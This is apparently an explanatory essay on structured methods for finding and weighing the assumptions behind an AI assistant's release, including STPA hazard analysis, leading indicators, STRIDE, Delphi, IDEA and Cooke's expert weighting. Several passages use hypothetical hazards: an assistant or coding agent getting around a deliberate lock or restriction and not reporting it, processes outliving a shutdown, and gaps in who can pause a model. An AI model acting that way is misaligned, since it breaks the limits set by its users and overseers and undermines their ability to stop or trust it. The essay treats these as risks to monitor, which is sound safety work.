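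Earlier experiments on related techniques gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, military analysts who used structured hypothesis testing were markedly more accurate in one exercise but hardly better in another. A 2004 MITRE experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people score each piece of evidence against every explanation. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. If experienced safety staff resemble the intelligence professionals, a procedure that works on students may help them less.

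Many analysts told RAND that the techniques took too long, but the dissertation on foreign affairs analysis suggests another reason analysts don't use them. In its survey of 80 analysts at one agency, about a third never used the techniques, and those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Analysts who had training in the techniques or thought them valuable were considerably more likely to use them. The survey can't show whether training increased use, since analysts who already liked the techniques may have sought out the training. Still, if colleagues say they have no time for a premortem, a safety lead could reasonably try a half-hour one before accepting that explanation.

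## Hazard analysis as a source of assumptions

A premortem or an assumptions check still depends on what people happen to think of. Safety engineers reduce this dependence by first drawing a model of the system that shows who controls what and how each controller learns what is going on, then asking the same few questions about every connection. In the invented release, an engineer who has to draw each route by which the safety team learns of a failure will see that there is only one, customers' reports, even if nobody has ever mentioned it in a meeting.

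### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because many accidents happen without any part of the system breaking. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook noise from sensors on the landing legs for a touchdown and switched off the engines too early. Leveson therefore treats safety as controlling how the whole system behaves, not only preventing its parts from failing.

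The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. In the invented release, one loss would be a customer permanently losing important files, and the hazard would be the assistant deleting files the customer wants to keep.

Next they draw the control structure, in which each controller gives commands to something below it and gets feedback in return. The customer tells the assistant what to do and reads its summaries. The assistant moves and edits files and gets error messages from the computer. The safety team can restrict or withdraw the assistant and receives customers' reports.

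In the third step the analysts take each command in turn and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the safety team's command to withdraw the assistant, they might write:

- The team doesn't withdraw the assistant while it is deleting files.
- The team withdraws it halfway through moving a customer's files, and some of them end up in neither place.
- The team withdraws it two months after the first deletion.
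- The team ends the withdrawal before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The controller might decide badly despite good information, or its information might be wrong or late. The command might fail to arrive, or it might arrive but not have the expected effect. Each scenario points to an assumption that would rule it out. The table lists the scenarios and assumptions for a withdrawal that comes too late.

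| Why the withdrawal comes too late | Assumption that would rule this out |
|---|---|
| The team sees the reports but takes a week to agree on what to do | Somebody can withdraw the assistant without waiting for a meeting |
| Customers haven't noticed that files are missing | Users report serious failures within a day (A5) |
| The command doesn't reach computers that are offline | The team can switch off every copy |
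| The assistant stops, but a small program it started goes on deleting files | Stopping the assistant also stops everything it has started |

Only A5 was on the team's original list. The analysts found the other three by following one command around the drawing, and they could do the same for every other command. They would still have to apply the negation test, because many assumptions found this way will not be load-bearing.

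The control structure diagram is the weak point because people have to draw it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains that safety engineers may have to reconstruct the control structure from interviews and technical documents. If nobody had told them about Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, they would have left those platforms off the diagram and asked no questions about them. They might have done better by first asking for a complete list of the places where the model runs.

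### When a controller's picture is wrong

Every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. If the controller is a person, this is their mental model. Accidents often happen because the model no longer matches the process, usually as a result of missing or wrong feedback.

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside. Gas built up and the reactor exploded. The plant's designers and operators had believed that the two substances would not react. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators also expected the pressure to fluctuate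 during a restart, so they mistook the warning signs for normal behaviour. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots.

A safety team's test results can go out of date in the same way when the company updates its model. A2 (the model behaves in use as it did in the tests) may have held for the version the team tested but not for the one customers now have. If complaints were slow to arrive, the team would keep believing that the assistant worked well.

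The analysts also have to consider the assistant's picture of the situation, because the assistant is a controller too. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. An assistant whose training rewarded finished jobs might treat a lock the customer put there on purpose as a fault to get around. No component has failed in that case, so an engineer who looks only for failures could miss the hazard.

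### Turning assumptions into leading indicators

Leveson uses the assumptions behind each control to decide what to monitor after a system goes into use. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening, so it serves much the same purpose as a signpost. She contrasts this with collecting figures in the hope that some will be useful. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

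Leveson's longest example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so Leveson says somebody must monitor traffic density and have the calculations redone if it changes.

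New controls introduce new assumptions. The designers worried that TCAS would distract pilots during take-off, so they let pilots turn off its instructions to climb or descend. They had to assume that pilots would do this only during take-off and certain landings. A team that makes its assistant ask permission before deleting anything similarly assumes that customers will read the question before they click "yes".

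Leveson also shows how to derive an indicator from an assumption. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA set up an independent authority to approve any exceptions to its technical requirements. NASA was assuming that engineers would go to this authority. That assumption could become false if reviews took so long that engineers started working around them, so a suitable indicator is the time that a review takes. NASA would make somebody responsible for recording it, and if it rose significantly, managers would find out why and change the process. Every indicator needs a record of the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check the indicator, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Leveson would consider an indicator for any assumption that could plausibly fail, even if failure seems unlikely.

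The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such checks might catch. Safety there depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty, and on airlines training their pilots to obey TCAS when it contradicted the controller. For some time before the accident, the control centre had been breaking the staffing rule at night and one of the airlines had not been giving the training, and apparently nobody was checking. Both facts would have been easy to discover beforehand, though they are easier to pick out in hindsight.

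El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler routine for road safety in the United Kingdom, described in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*. For every command or piece of feedback in the drawing, they ask about its availability, timing, accuracy, authority and boundary (the conditions under which somebody relies on it). They write each answer as a sentence stating who assumes what, then add an indicator, a threshold and a corrective action. The table applies the five questions to customers' reports in the invented release.

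| Question | What the safety team assumes | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Customers who notice a failure know how to report it | Visits to the report form that end without a report |
| Timing | Reports of serious failures arrive within a day (A5) | Time between a failure in the logs and the report of it |
| Accuracy | Reports describe what the assistant actually did | Share of reports that the logs contradict |
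| Authority | Everyone knows who may dismiss a report as harmless | Reports that nobody has dealt with after two days |
| Boundary | Reports are a fair guide even to files that customers seldom open | Failures that a monthly inspection finds and no customer reported |

Four of the five indicators depend on somebody reading logs, inspecting files or following up reports, and the invented team has assigned nobody to read logs or inspect files. El Badaoui and colleagues applied their routine to the British road network to show that it was feasible, but that doesn't show whether it prevents accidents.

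### An application to frontier developers

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical AI developer whose own engineers use a coding agent. They based the developer on current law and on documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed it already had monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent could do.

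The researchers' control structure had three controllers: a safety and security group, a software engineer and the agent. A language model suggested about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers checked these, then used a second copy of the model to sort them into about 30 types. In one type, the agent finds another route when a restriction blocks it, which is how A4 would fail.

The researchers drew particular attention to the command that shuts down an agent, because it could come too late even if everybody did their job. The safety group might need approval before acting, or the warning might wait in a queue. According to the public documents, people review a suspicious session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. A developer that relies on this review assumes that the agent can't do anything hard to undo before then. Tests of the model alone can't show whether that is true, because it also depends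 on how quickly people respond.

One of the companion methods, STECA, looks for gaps in a written description of who controls what. The published frameworks named nobody to carry out four important jobs:

- keeping the rules on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

These frameworks named somebody who could allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who could cut back its use. A reader could easily assume that somebody has that power.

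The other method, FRAM, is used to find ways that ordinary work can weaken a good design. The researchers noticed that when a company installs a new model, the company's monitors are still set up for the old one. The company is then relying on something very like A3, the assumption that the new model has the last one's faults. They also noticed that a human reviewer sees the agent's explanation alongside its code. The reviewer may then check the code against that explanation, which would make the review a less independent safeguard than the company believes.

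These are gaps in what developers have published. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal list of hazards, and they say the missing jobs may well have owners the companies haven't disclosed. They also couldn't confirm that any of the scenarios happens in practice. A safety team could quickly find out whether those jobs have owners at its own company by asking who is allowed to pause a model on a Sunday night.

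### Comparing STPA with an older method

Chemical engineers usually run a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. Leveson describes a comparison that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. An expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before a fertiliser plant opened. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because a gas supply valve was not designed to close when one unit shut down, a flaw the HAZOP team had missed. A separate team that didn't know about the fire then applied STPA to the original design and found the flaw, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

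According to Leveson, the HAZOP team also overlooked operators' mistaken beliefs about the automation and designers' untested beliefs about the operators. AI safety teams need to find the same kinds of assumptions. But Leveson invented STPA, the comparison covered a single plant, and she says that most published comparisons are poor. The STPA team may also have been more skilled than the HAZOP team. Judging how likely that is requires knowing how much two teams' findings differ when both use the same method.

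### Whether two teams find the same things

Two teams can produce very different hazard analyses of the same process. In 2009, two groups of staff from large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust studied how their hospitals used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily somebody would detect it. The groups mapped the process in much the same way. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they would have tackled different failures first.

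Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the groups' findings with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. Perhaps people who go through the steps of giving a drug tend to imagine doing a step badly and forget that someone might skip it. STPA makes analysts consider the missing action every time, since it is the first of the four kinds of unsafe control.

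Only 14 of the 70 people invited took part in this study, and hospital staff don't report every incident. Still, the participants worked with these drugs and could draw on long experience of what goes wrong. A team studying a new AI model has much less experience, so there is little reason to expect its members to agree more than they did.

A closer comparison is STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats in software. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, then use checklists to look for six kinds of threat, such as somebody impersonating a user or changing data. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science try it over three years, mostly on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They measured what share of the listed threats were real (precision)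 and what share of the real threats the students had listed (recall). They concluded that STRIDE was not hard to learn but took a lot of time, and that the students overlooked many threats.

In STRIDE, an unexamined assumption can also shorten the list of threats. The analysts write down their security assumptions at the start, then use them to decide which threats apply. If they assume that nobody can listen in on a connection, they will discard the eavesdropping threats. A reader who sees only the final list can't tell whether the analysts dismissed those threats or never thought of them. A safety team should therefore keep each discarded item with the assumption that removed it.

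Changing the method doesn't reliably fix the problem. One experiment compared two versions of STRIDE, one that examines each element of the diagram and another that examines each interaction between elements. The element version had better precision and found more threats per hour. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the experiment with different students, and the interaction version did better on both measures. In an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), participants who assessed risk early listed twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The latter group found more of the less important threats and finished sooner. So two competent teams may produce different lists partly because they spent their time differently.

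### Estimating how much both teams missed

Measuring recall requires a full list of the right answers, which nobody has for a new AI model. But if two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of recall. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

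Suppose one team lists 12 assumptions behind the invented release, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second team's list can be used to test the first team, which found 6 of the 10 assumptions on it, or 60 per cent. If the first team also found 60 per cent of all the assumptions there are, then its 12 are 60 per cent of the total:

total = 12 / (6/10) = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

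So about four assumptions are on neither list. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. The estimated total would have been 24 if the teams had shared five assumptions, and about 17 if they had shared seven. The teams also have to decide whether differently worded items are the same, which can easily change the overlap by one or two.

The calculation requires that the second team be no more likely to find the assumptions the first team found than the ones the first team missed. This is rarely true. Some assumptions are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both teams can also miss the same assumptions, perhaps because they read the same test report. If there were ten more assumptions that neither team would ever think of, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. It is safer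 to treat the estimate as a minimum, unless the teams divided the work between them, in which case they would share few items and the estimate could be much too high.

For the two hospital groups, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. They had found 83 between them. A manager who knew this estimate still could not have told from the lists that omitted doses were among the missing failures.

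The estimate is more useful if the two teams have different blind spots. One team could be the people who built the assistant, and the other could be support staff who deal with customers. The teams should not both ask the same language model for ideas, because they would then tend to miss the same things. Shebl and colleagues concluded that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. The hospital groups could have found the omitted doses by reading the trust's incident reports before they began, and a safety team could likewise start by reading complaints about its previous model.

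## Asking experts for probabilities

To judge which assumptions on its list are likely to fail, a team can ask people who know the system to put a probability on each one. Researchers have been developing ways of doing this since the 1950s, mostly for fields such as nuclear safety and climate science. When they tested experts on questions with known answers, most were overconfident.

### Turning an assumption into a question

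Two engineers may both give A5 ("Users report serious failures within a day") an 80 per cent chance and mean different things. One may mean that most users will report failures that quickly, while the other means that at least one user will. Both could then claim to have been right whatever happens after the release. The team can prevent this by replacing each assumption with a question that has a definite answer, and deciding beforehand how it will find that answer.

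| Assumption | Question about the first month | How the team will find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A1: requests resemble the old ones | What share of requests will fit none of last year's categories? | Sort 1,000 requests chosen at random |
| A2: the model behaves as it did in tests | By how many percentage points will its failure rate in use exceed its rate in tests? | Mark a sample of real jobs by the rules used in the tests |
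| A3: faults are those of the last model | How many of the ten commonest faults were also among the last model's ten? | Compare the two lists |
| A4: it stops when blocked and says so | In what share of jobs with a locked folder will it get in another way and not mention it? | Read the logs of 500 such jobs |
| A5: users report failures within a day | How many days will pass before half of the customers who lost a file have reported it? | Ask a sample of customers to check what the assistant deleted |

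The question for A5 refers to half of the customers because an average would be impossible to calculate if some never report a loss. The last column shows how much work the answers require. If nobody has time to read 500 logs, the team will never learn whether its estimate for A4 was any good.

Even careful researchers write ambiguous questions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from a language model that could solve a given test problem. The experts wanted to know how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or only once. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

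One outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If an engineer estimates a 20 per cent chance that the company will have to withdraw the assistant, and the company does withdraw it, her estimate may still have been reasonable. The team can judge her only over many such questions. Some questions have no observable answer at all. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that the chance of a certain kind of attacker succeeding against a certain kind of target is a rate under stated conditions, and that any single attack is consistent with a wide range of rates. Many questions about AI risk are like this, and for these a team can at best check how the same people perform on similar questions that do have answers.

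### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, in which experts answer in writing over several rounds, has four steps:

1. A facilitator gives every expert the same briefing and the same questions.
2. Each expert works alone and returns an estimate with written reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and the arguments, including those for unusual answers, without names.
4. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the third step until the answers settle.

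An engineer who gives assumption A4 a 40 per cent chance of failing when her colleagues give it 5 per cent can explain her estimate without her manager knowing it is hers.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of people's independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about as accurate in two. They also usually beat ordinary discussion groups, though not other structured procedures. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so this is only moderate evidence about specialists.

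Delphi's main drawback is the time it takes. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically lasts three to four months. For a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. A large panel can still be worthwhile for questions that stay the same for a while, such as those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts compared kinds of AI risk. But a company that releases a model every few months needs a quicker method.

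### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shortened form of Delphi. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends IDEA for AI. The experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them, usually with a facilitator. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

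The experts don't have to agree. They discuss their answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and anyone who still disagrees at the end gives a different number. In the malware workshop, one expert first answered 75 per cent to the easiest question, while the other two in the group said about 25 per cent. After five minutes of discussion, that expert's answer was 30 per cent. The discussion may have corrected a mistake, or the expert may have given in to the other two. To find out which happened, a facilitator should ask experts to write down why they changed their answers.

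For quantities, IDEA uses a question with four steps. About A5, the facilitator would ask:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of days before half of the affected customers have reported the loss?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Suppose the engineer gives a lower limit of 2 days, an upper limit of 10 days and a best guess of 4 days, and is 60 per cent confident in her range. Her colleagues will have chosen other levels of confidence, so the facilitator stretches everybody's range to the same level, say 90 per cent. A common rule multiplies the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. Her lower limit becomes 4 − (2 × 1.5) = 1 day, and her upper limit 4 + (6 × 1.5) = 13 days. The rule is crude, and for some answers it gives a negative number of days,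 which the facilitator has to replace with zero.

The older way is to ask directly for a range that the expert is 90 per cent sure of. People are very bad at this. In *Managing Overconfidence* (1992), J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker reported tests in which managers gave 90 per cent ranges for facts about their own industry or company. About 10 per cent of the true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 50 per cent did for managers in the oil industry and 64 per cent did for securities analysts.

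Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Fiona Fidler and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in 2010, with ecologists and epidemiologists among the participants. The four-step question reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. It probably helps partly because people can give the range that comes naturally and then say they are only 60 per cent sure of it. A safety team can adopt the question with little effort, but should still treat the resulting 90 per cent ranges as too narrow until it has checked some of them.

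### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to check experts before relying on them. The experts answer test questions from their own field to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. These numbers, called quantiles, divide the possible answers into four bins.

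A well-calibrated expert will find 5 per cent of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Suppose that an engineer answers ten test questions with these results:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between her 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 |
| Between her 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 |
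| Above her 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 |

Six of the ten answers fell outside her 90 per cent ranges. To measure how bad this is, the analyst takes each observed count, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of observed over expected, adds up the results and doubles the total:

2 × (3 ln 6 + 2 ln 0.444 + 2 ln 0.444 + 3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0

If she were perfectly calibrated, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four counts must add up to ten). Her calibration score is the probability of getting 15.0 or more under that distribution, which is about 0.0018. Only about one perfectly calibrated expert in 550 would do this badly by chance. A colleague with 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the four bins would have a statistic of 0.89 and a score of about 0.83.

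Calibration alone would reward vagueness, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges. Cooke therefore added an information score, which measures how concentrated each expert's estimate is. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and widens it by 10 per cent at each end. For each of an expert's four bins, she calculates *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the bin's probability and *r* is its share of the widened range, and then adds the results.

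If the whole range is 0 to 100 days, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 days has spread the probability evenly and scores exactly zero. One who answers 10, 20 and 40 days has bins that cover 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent of the range:

0.05 ln 0.5 + 0.45 ln 4.5 + 0.45 ln 2.25 + 0.05 ln 0.083 ≈ 0.88

An expert's information score is averaged over all the questions, and her weight is proportional to her calibration multiplied by her information score. The analyst gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, then combines the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Calibration usually affects the weights far more than information does, because it can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds. If the first engineer had an information score of 2 and her colleague had 0.88, their products would be 0.0036 and 0.73, and the colleague would get more than 99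 per cent of the weight.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, examined 33 professional studies that had used the method and found that fewer than a third of the 320 experts were statistically accurate. The experts were answering questions about their own subjects, knew they would be scored, and in many cases had some training in giving probabilities. There is no obvious reason to expect safety engineers to do better without practice.

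### Choosing the test questions

A safety team could write test questions from the company's records of earlier releases, such as how many customers told the previous assistant not to interrupt them. Engineers who have seen the answer can't be tested on that question. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and much of the work is finding questions that are relevant, have reliable answers and are unfamiliar to the experts.

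Ten questions may also be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that an analyst would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. With ten questions, an analyst can identify someone whose ranges miss the true value six times out of ten, but can't reliably tell a good expert from a fairly good one.

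The questions should also be about different things, because the calibration score assumes that the answers are independent, as Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. If all ten questions are about the same month, and a tax deadline made customers unusually busy then, many of the answers will be higher than anybody expected, and a well-calibrated engineer will get a terrible score because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test using the usual score rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent.

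Adding more questions of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. In three real studies that Calleo re-analysed, sets of 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the total can never exceed the equivalent of about 15 independent questions, however many are added. A team would therefore learn more from ten questions spread over several releases and products than from thirty questions about last month.

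### Whether weighting the experts helps

The obvious alternative is to weight experts equally, which requires no test questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a set of 45 early comparisons in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But the researchers scored both methods on the same questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set Cooke's weights, which gave Cooke's weights an advantage.

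In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke used the 33 newer studies to compare performance weights with equal weights more fairly. They set the weights using 80 per cent of a study's test questions, scored the results on the rest, and repeated this for every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, down from 32 when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results. Chance alone would produce a result this good about once in a thousand tries.

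However, the measure was calibration multiplied by information. On the unseen questions, the performance-weighted estimates were much more precise than the equal-weighted ones but less well calibrated. A safety team should probably care more about calibration, since a precise but wrong estimate could lead it to approve a dangerous release. A team could reasonably start with equal weights and add performance weights once it has enough past questions to show that they help.

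How people express their estimates seems to matter more than how much weight each person gets. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed answers from 530 experts to 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result was a 46 per cent improvement on the simplest method, averaging their middle estimates. Weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 65 per cent, so more than two thirds of the gain came from asking for ranges and using them. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that experts' single-number forecasts are occasionally so far off that their average may not stabilise, however many people contribute.

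### When to trust an expert's intuition

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the expert feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Klein, who developed the premortem, had studied the good intuitions of fire commanders and nurses, and he worked with Kahneman, who had studied errors of intuition, to find out why they disagreed.

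AI safety work partly meets the first condition. A model's failure rates may be fairly steady from week to week, but the company replaces the model every few months, and what an engineer learned from the last one may not apply to the next. Customers also change what they ask for once they find out what a new assistant can do.

Feedback varies even more between tasks. An engineer who predicts a test result learns within hours whether she was right, but she may wait months if she predicts how customers will react to deleted files. If she persuades the company to withhold a model, she will never learn how it would have behaved in public. Silence from customers can also mislead her if A5 is false.

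Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals can have expertise in some parts of their job and none in others, without knowing where the boundary lies. On their account, a team should give some weight to an experienced tester's hunch that a model will fail the next test, much less to her hunch about customers, and very little to anyone's hunch about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Teams can improve the second condition deliberately. Russo and Schoemaker describe how Shell trained young geologists who gave a 40 per cent chance of finding oil at sites where only one or two wells in ten produced any. Shell gave them files on old wells, asked for probabilities and then told them what the drillers had found. Their calibration improved markedly. A safety team could do the same with old incident reports, hiding the outcome until each engineer has written down an estimate. (Direct tests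 of how well AI researchers predict results are a separate body of evidence.)

### From benchmark scores to risk

AI researchers have used these methods mainly to work out what a test score implies about harm. In an early attempt, Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to the malware workshop. Eleven accepted, nine took part and seven answered every question. The researchers removed the two who misread the question, which left five for the harder problems.

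In a two-hour workshop, the researchers told the experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25 per cent chance of creating working malware, then showed them five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each problem, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest problem its language model could solve. They put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of late 2024, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole set.

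The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same information. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B thought that the model would help only a little, because real malware development is messier than hacking exercises. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. By the third problem, Group B's published estimates came from only two people.

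This disagreement is probably the most useful result of the workshop. The two groups agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about whether success in an exercise predicts success in a real attack. Researchers could test that assumption by watching people attempt a realistic task with and without a model. If the researchers had published only the average, readers would not have known to investigate this question.

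Some participants also noticed that the format raised their estimates, because the problems came in order of difficulty and each seemed to need a higher number than the last. A facilitator could avoid this by shuffling the problems.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to whole attacks. They calculated yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the factors for one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had about 50 estimates to make (ten quantities at five levels of AI ability), each with a range and reasons. The work took weeks or months.

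The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100 per cent. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert may have overlooked. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently ignored disagreement when deciding how sure to be. However, the group's average could be wrong, and a lone expert could be right to be confident.

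To test how closely experts read the figures they are given, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and he was checking probabilities rather than producing them.

The researchers who built the ransomware model advise against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now. They think the numbers are still worth publishing because other experts can then say which ones they dispute.

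### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case needs many claims to be true at once, so it is hard to be highly confident in its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. If each has a 95 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all seven hold, the developer needs 99.3 per cent confidence in each.

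A probability as precise as 99.3 per cent is hard to check. If a team is well calibrated, fewer than one in a hundred of the claims it holds with that confidence should be false, so it would need to check several hundred claims to test its calibration.

If the team in the invented release gives each of its five assumptions a 90 per cent chance of holding, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent. But they probably aren't independent. The chance is 90 per cent if one misunderstanding about the new model would make all five fail together, and 50 per cent if no two could fail together. A team that estimates the assumptions one at a time should therefore also ask its experts, "If A3 were false, how likely would A4 be to hold?"

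To estimate how likely doubts about the safety case were to be true, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of human experts. They assigned the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together. They estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers have a disincentive to shut systems down, and a 19 per cent chance that models scheme to get around fine-tuning.

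When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Several of the doubts would also make poor questions. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" does not specify how many attacks or for how long, so nobody could determine whether the estimate of 69 per cent was too high.

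The researchers tested the procedure on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though it gave less extreme probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. If 30 per cent of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "30 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated.

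### Language models as panel members

Simulated experts are attractive because human experts are scarce and slow. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues compared their nine human experts with five simulated ones played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors together, two factors that are each 70 per cent lower give a product that is 91 per cent lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

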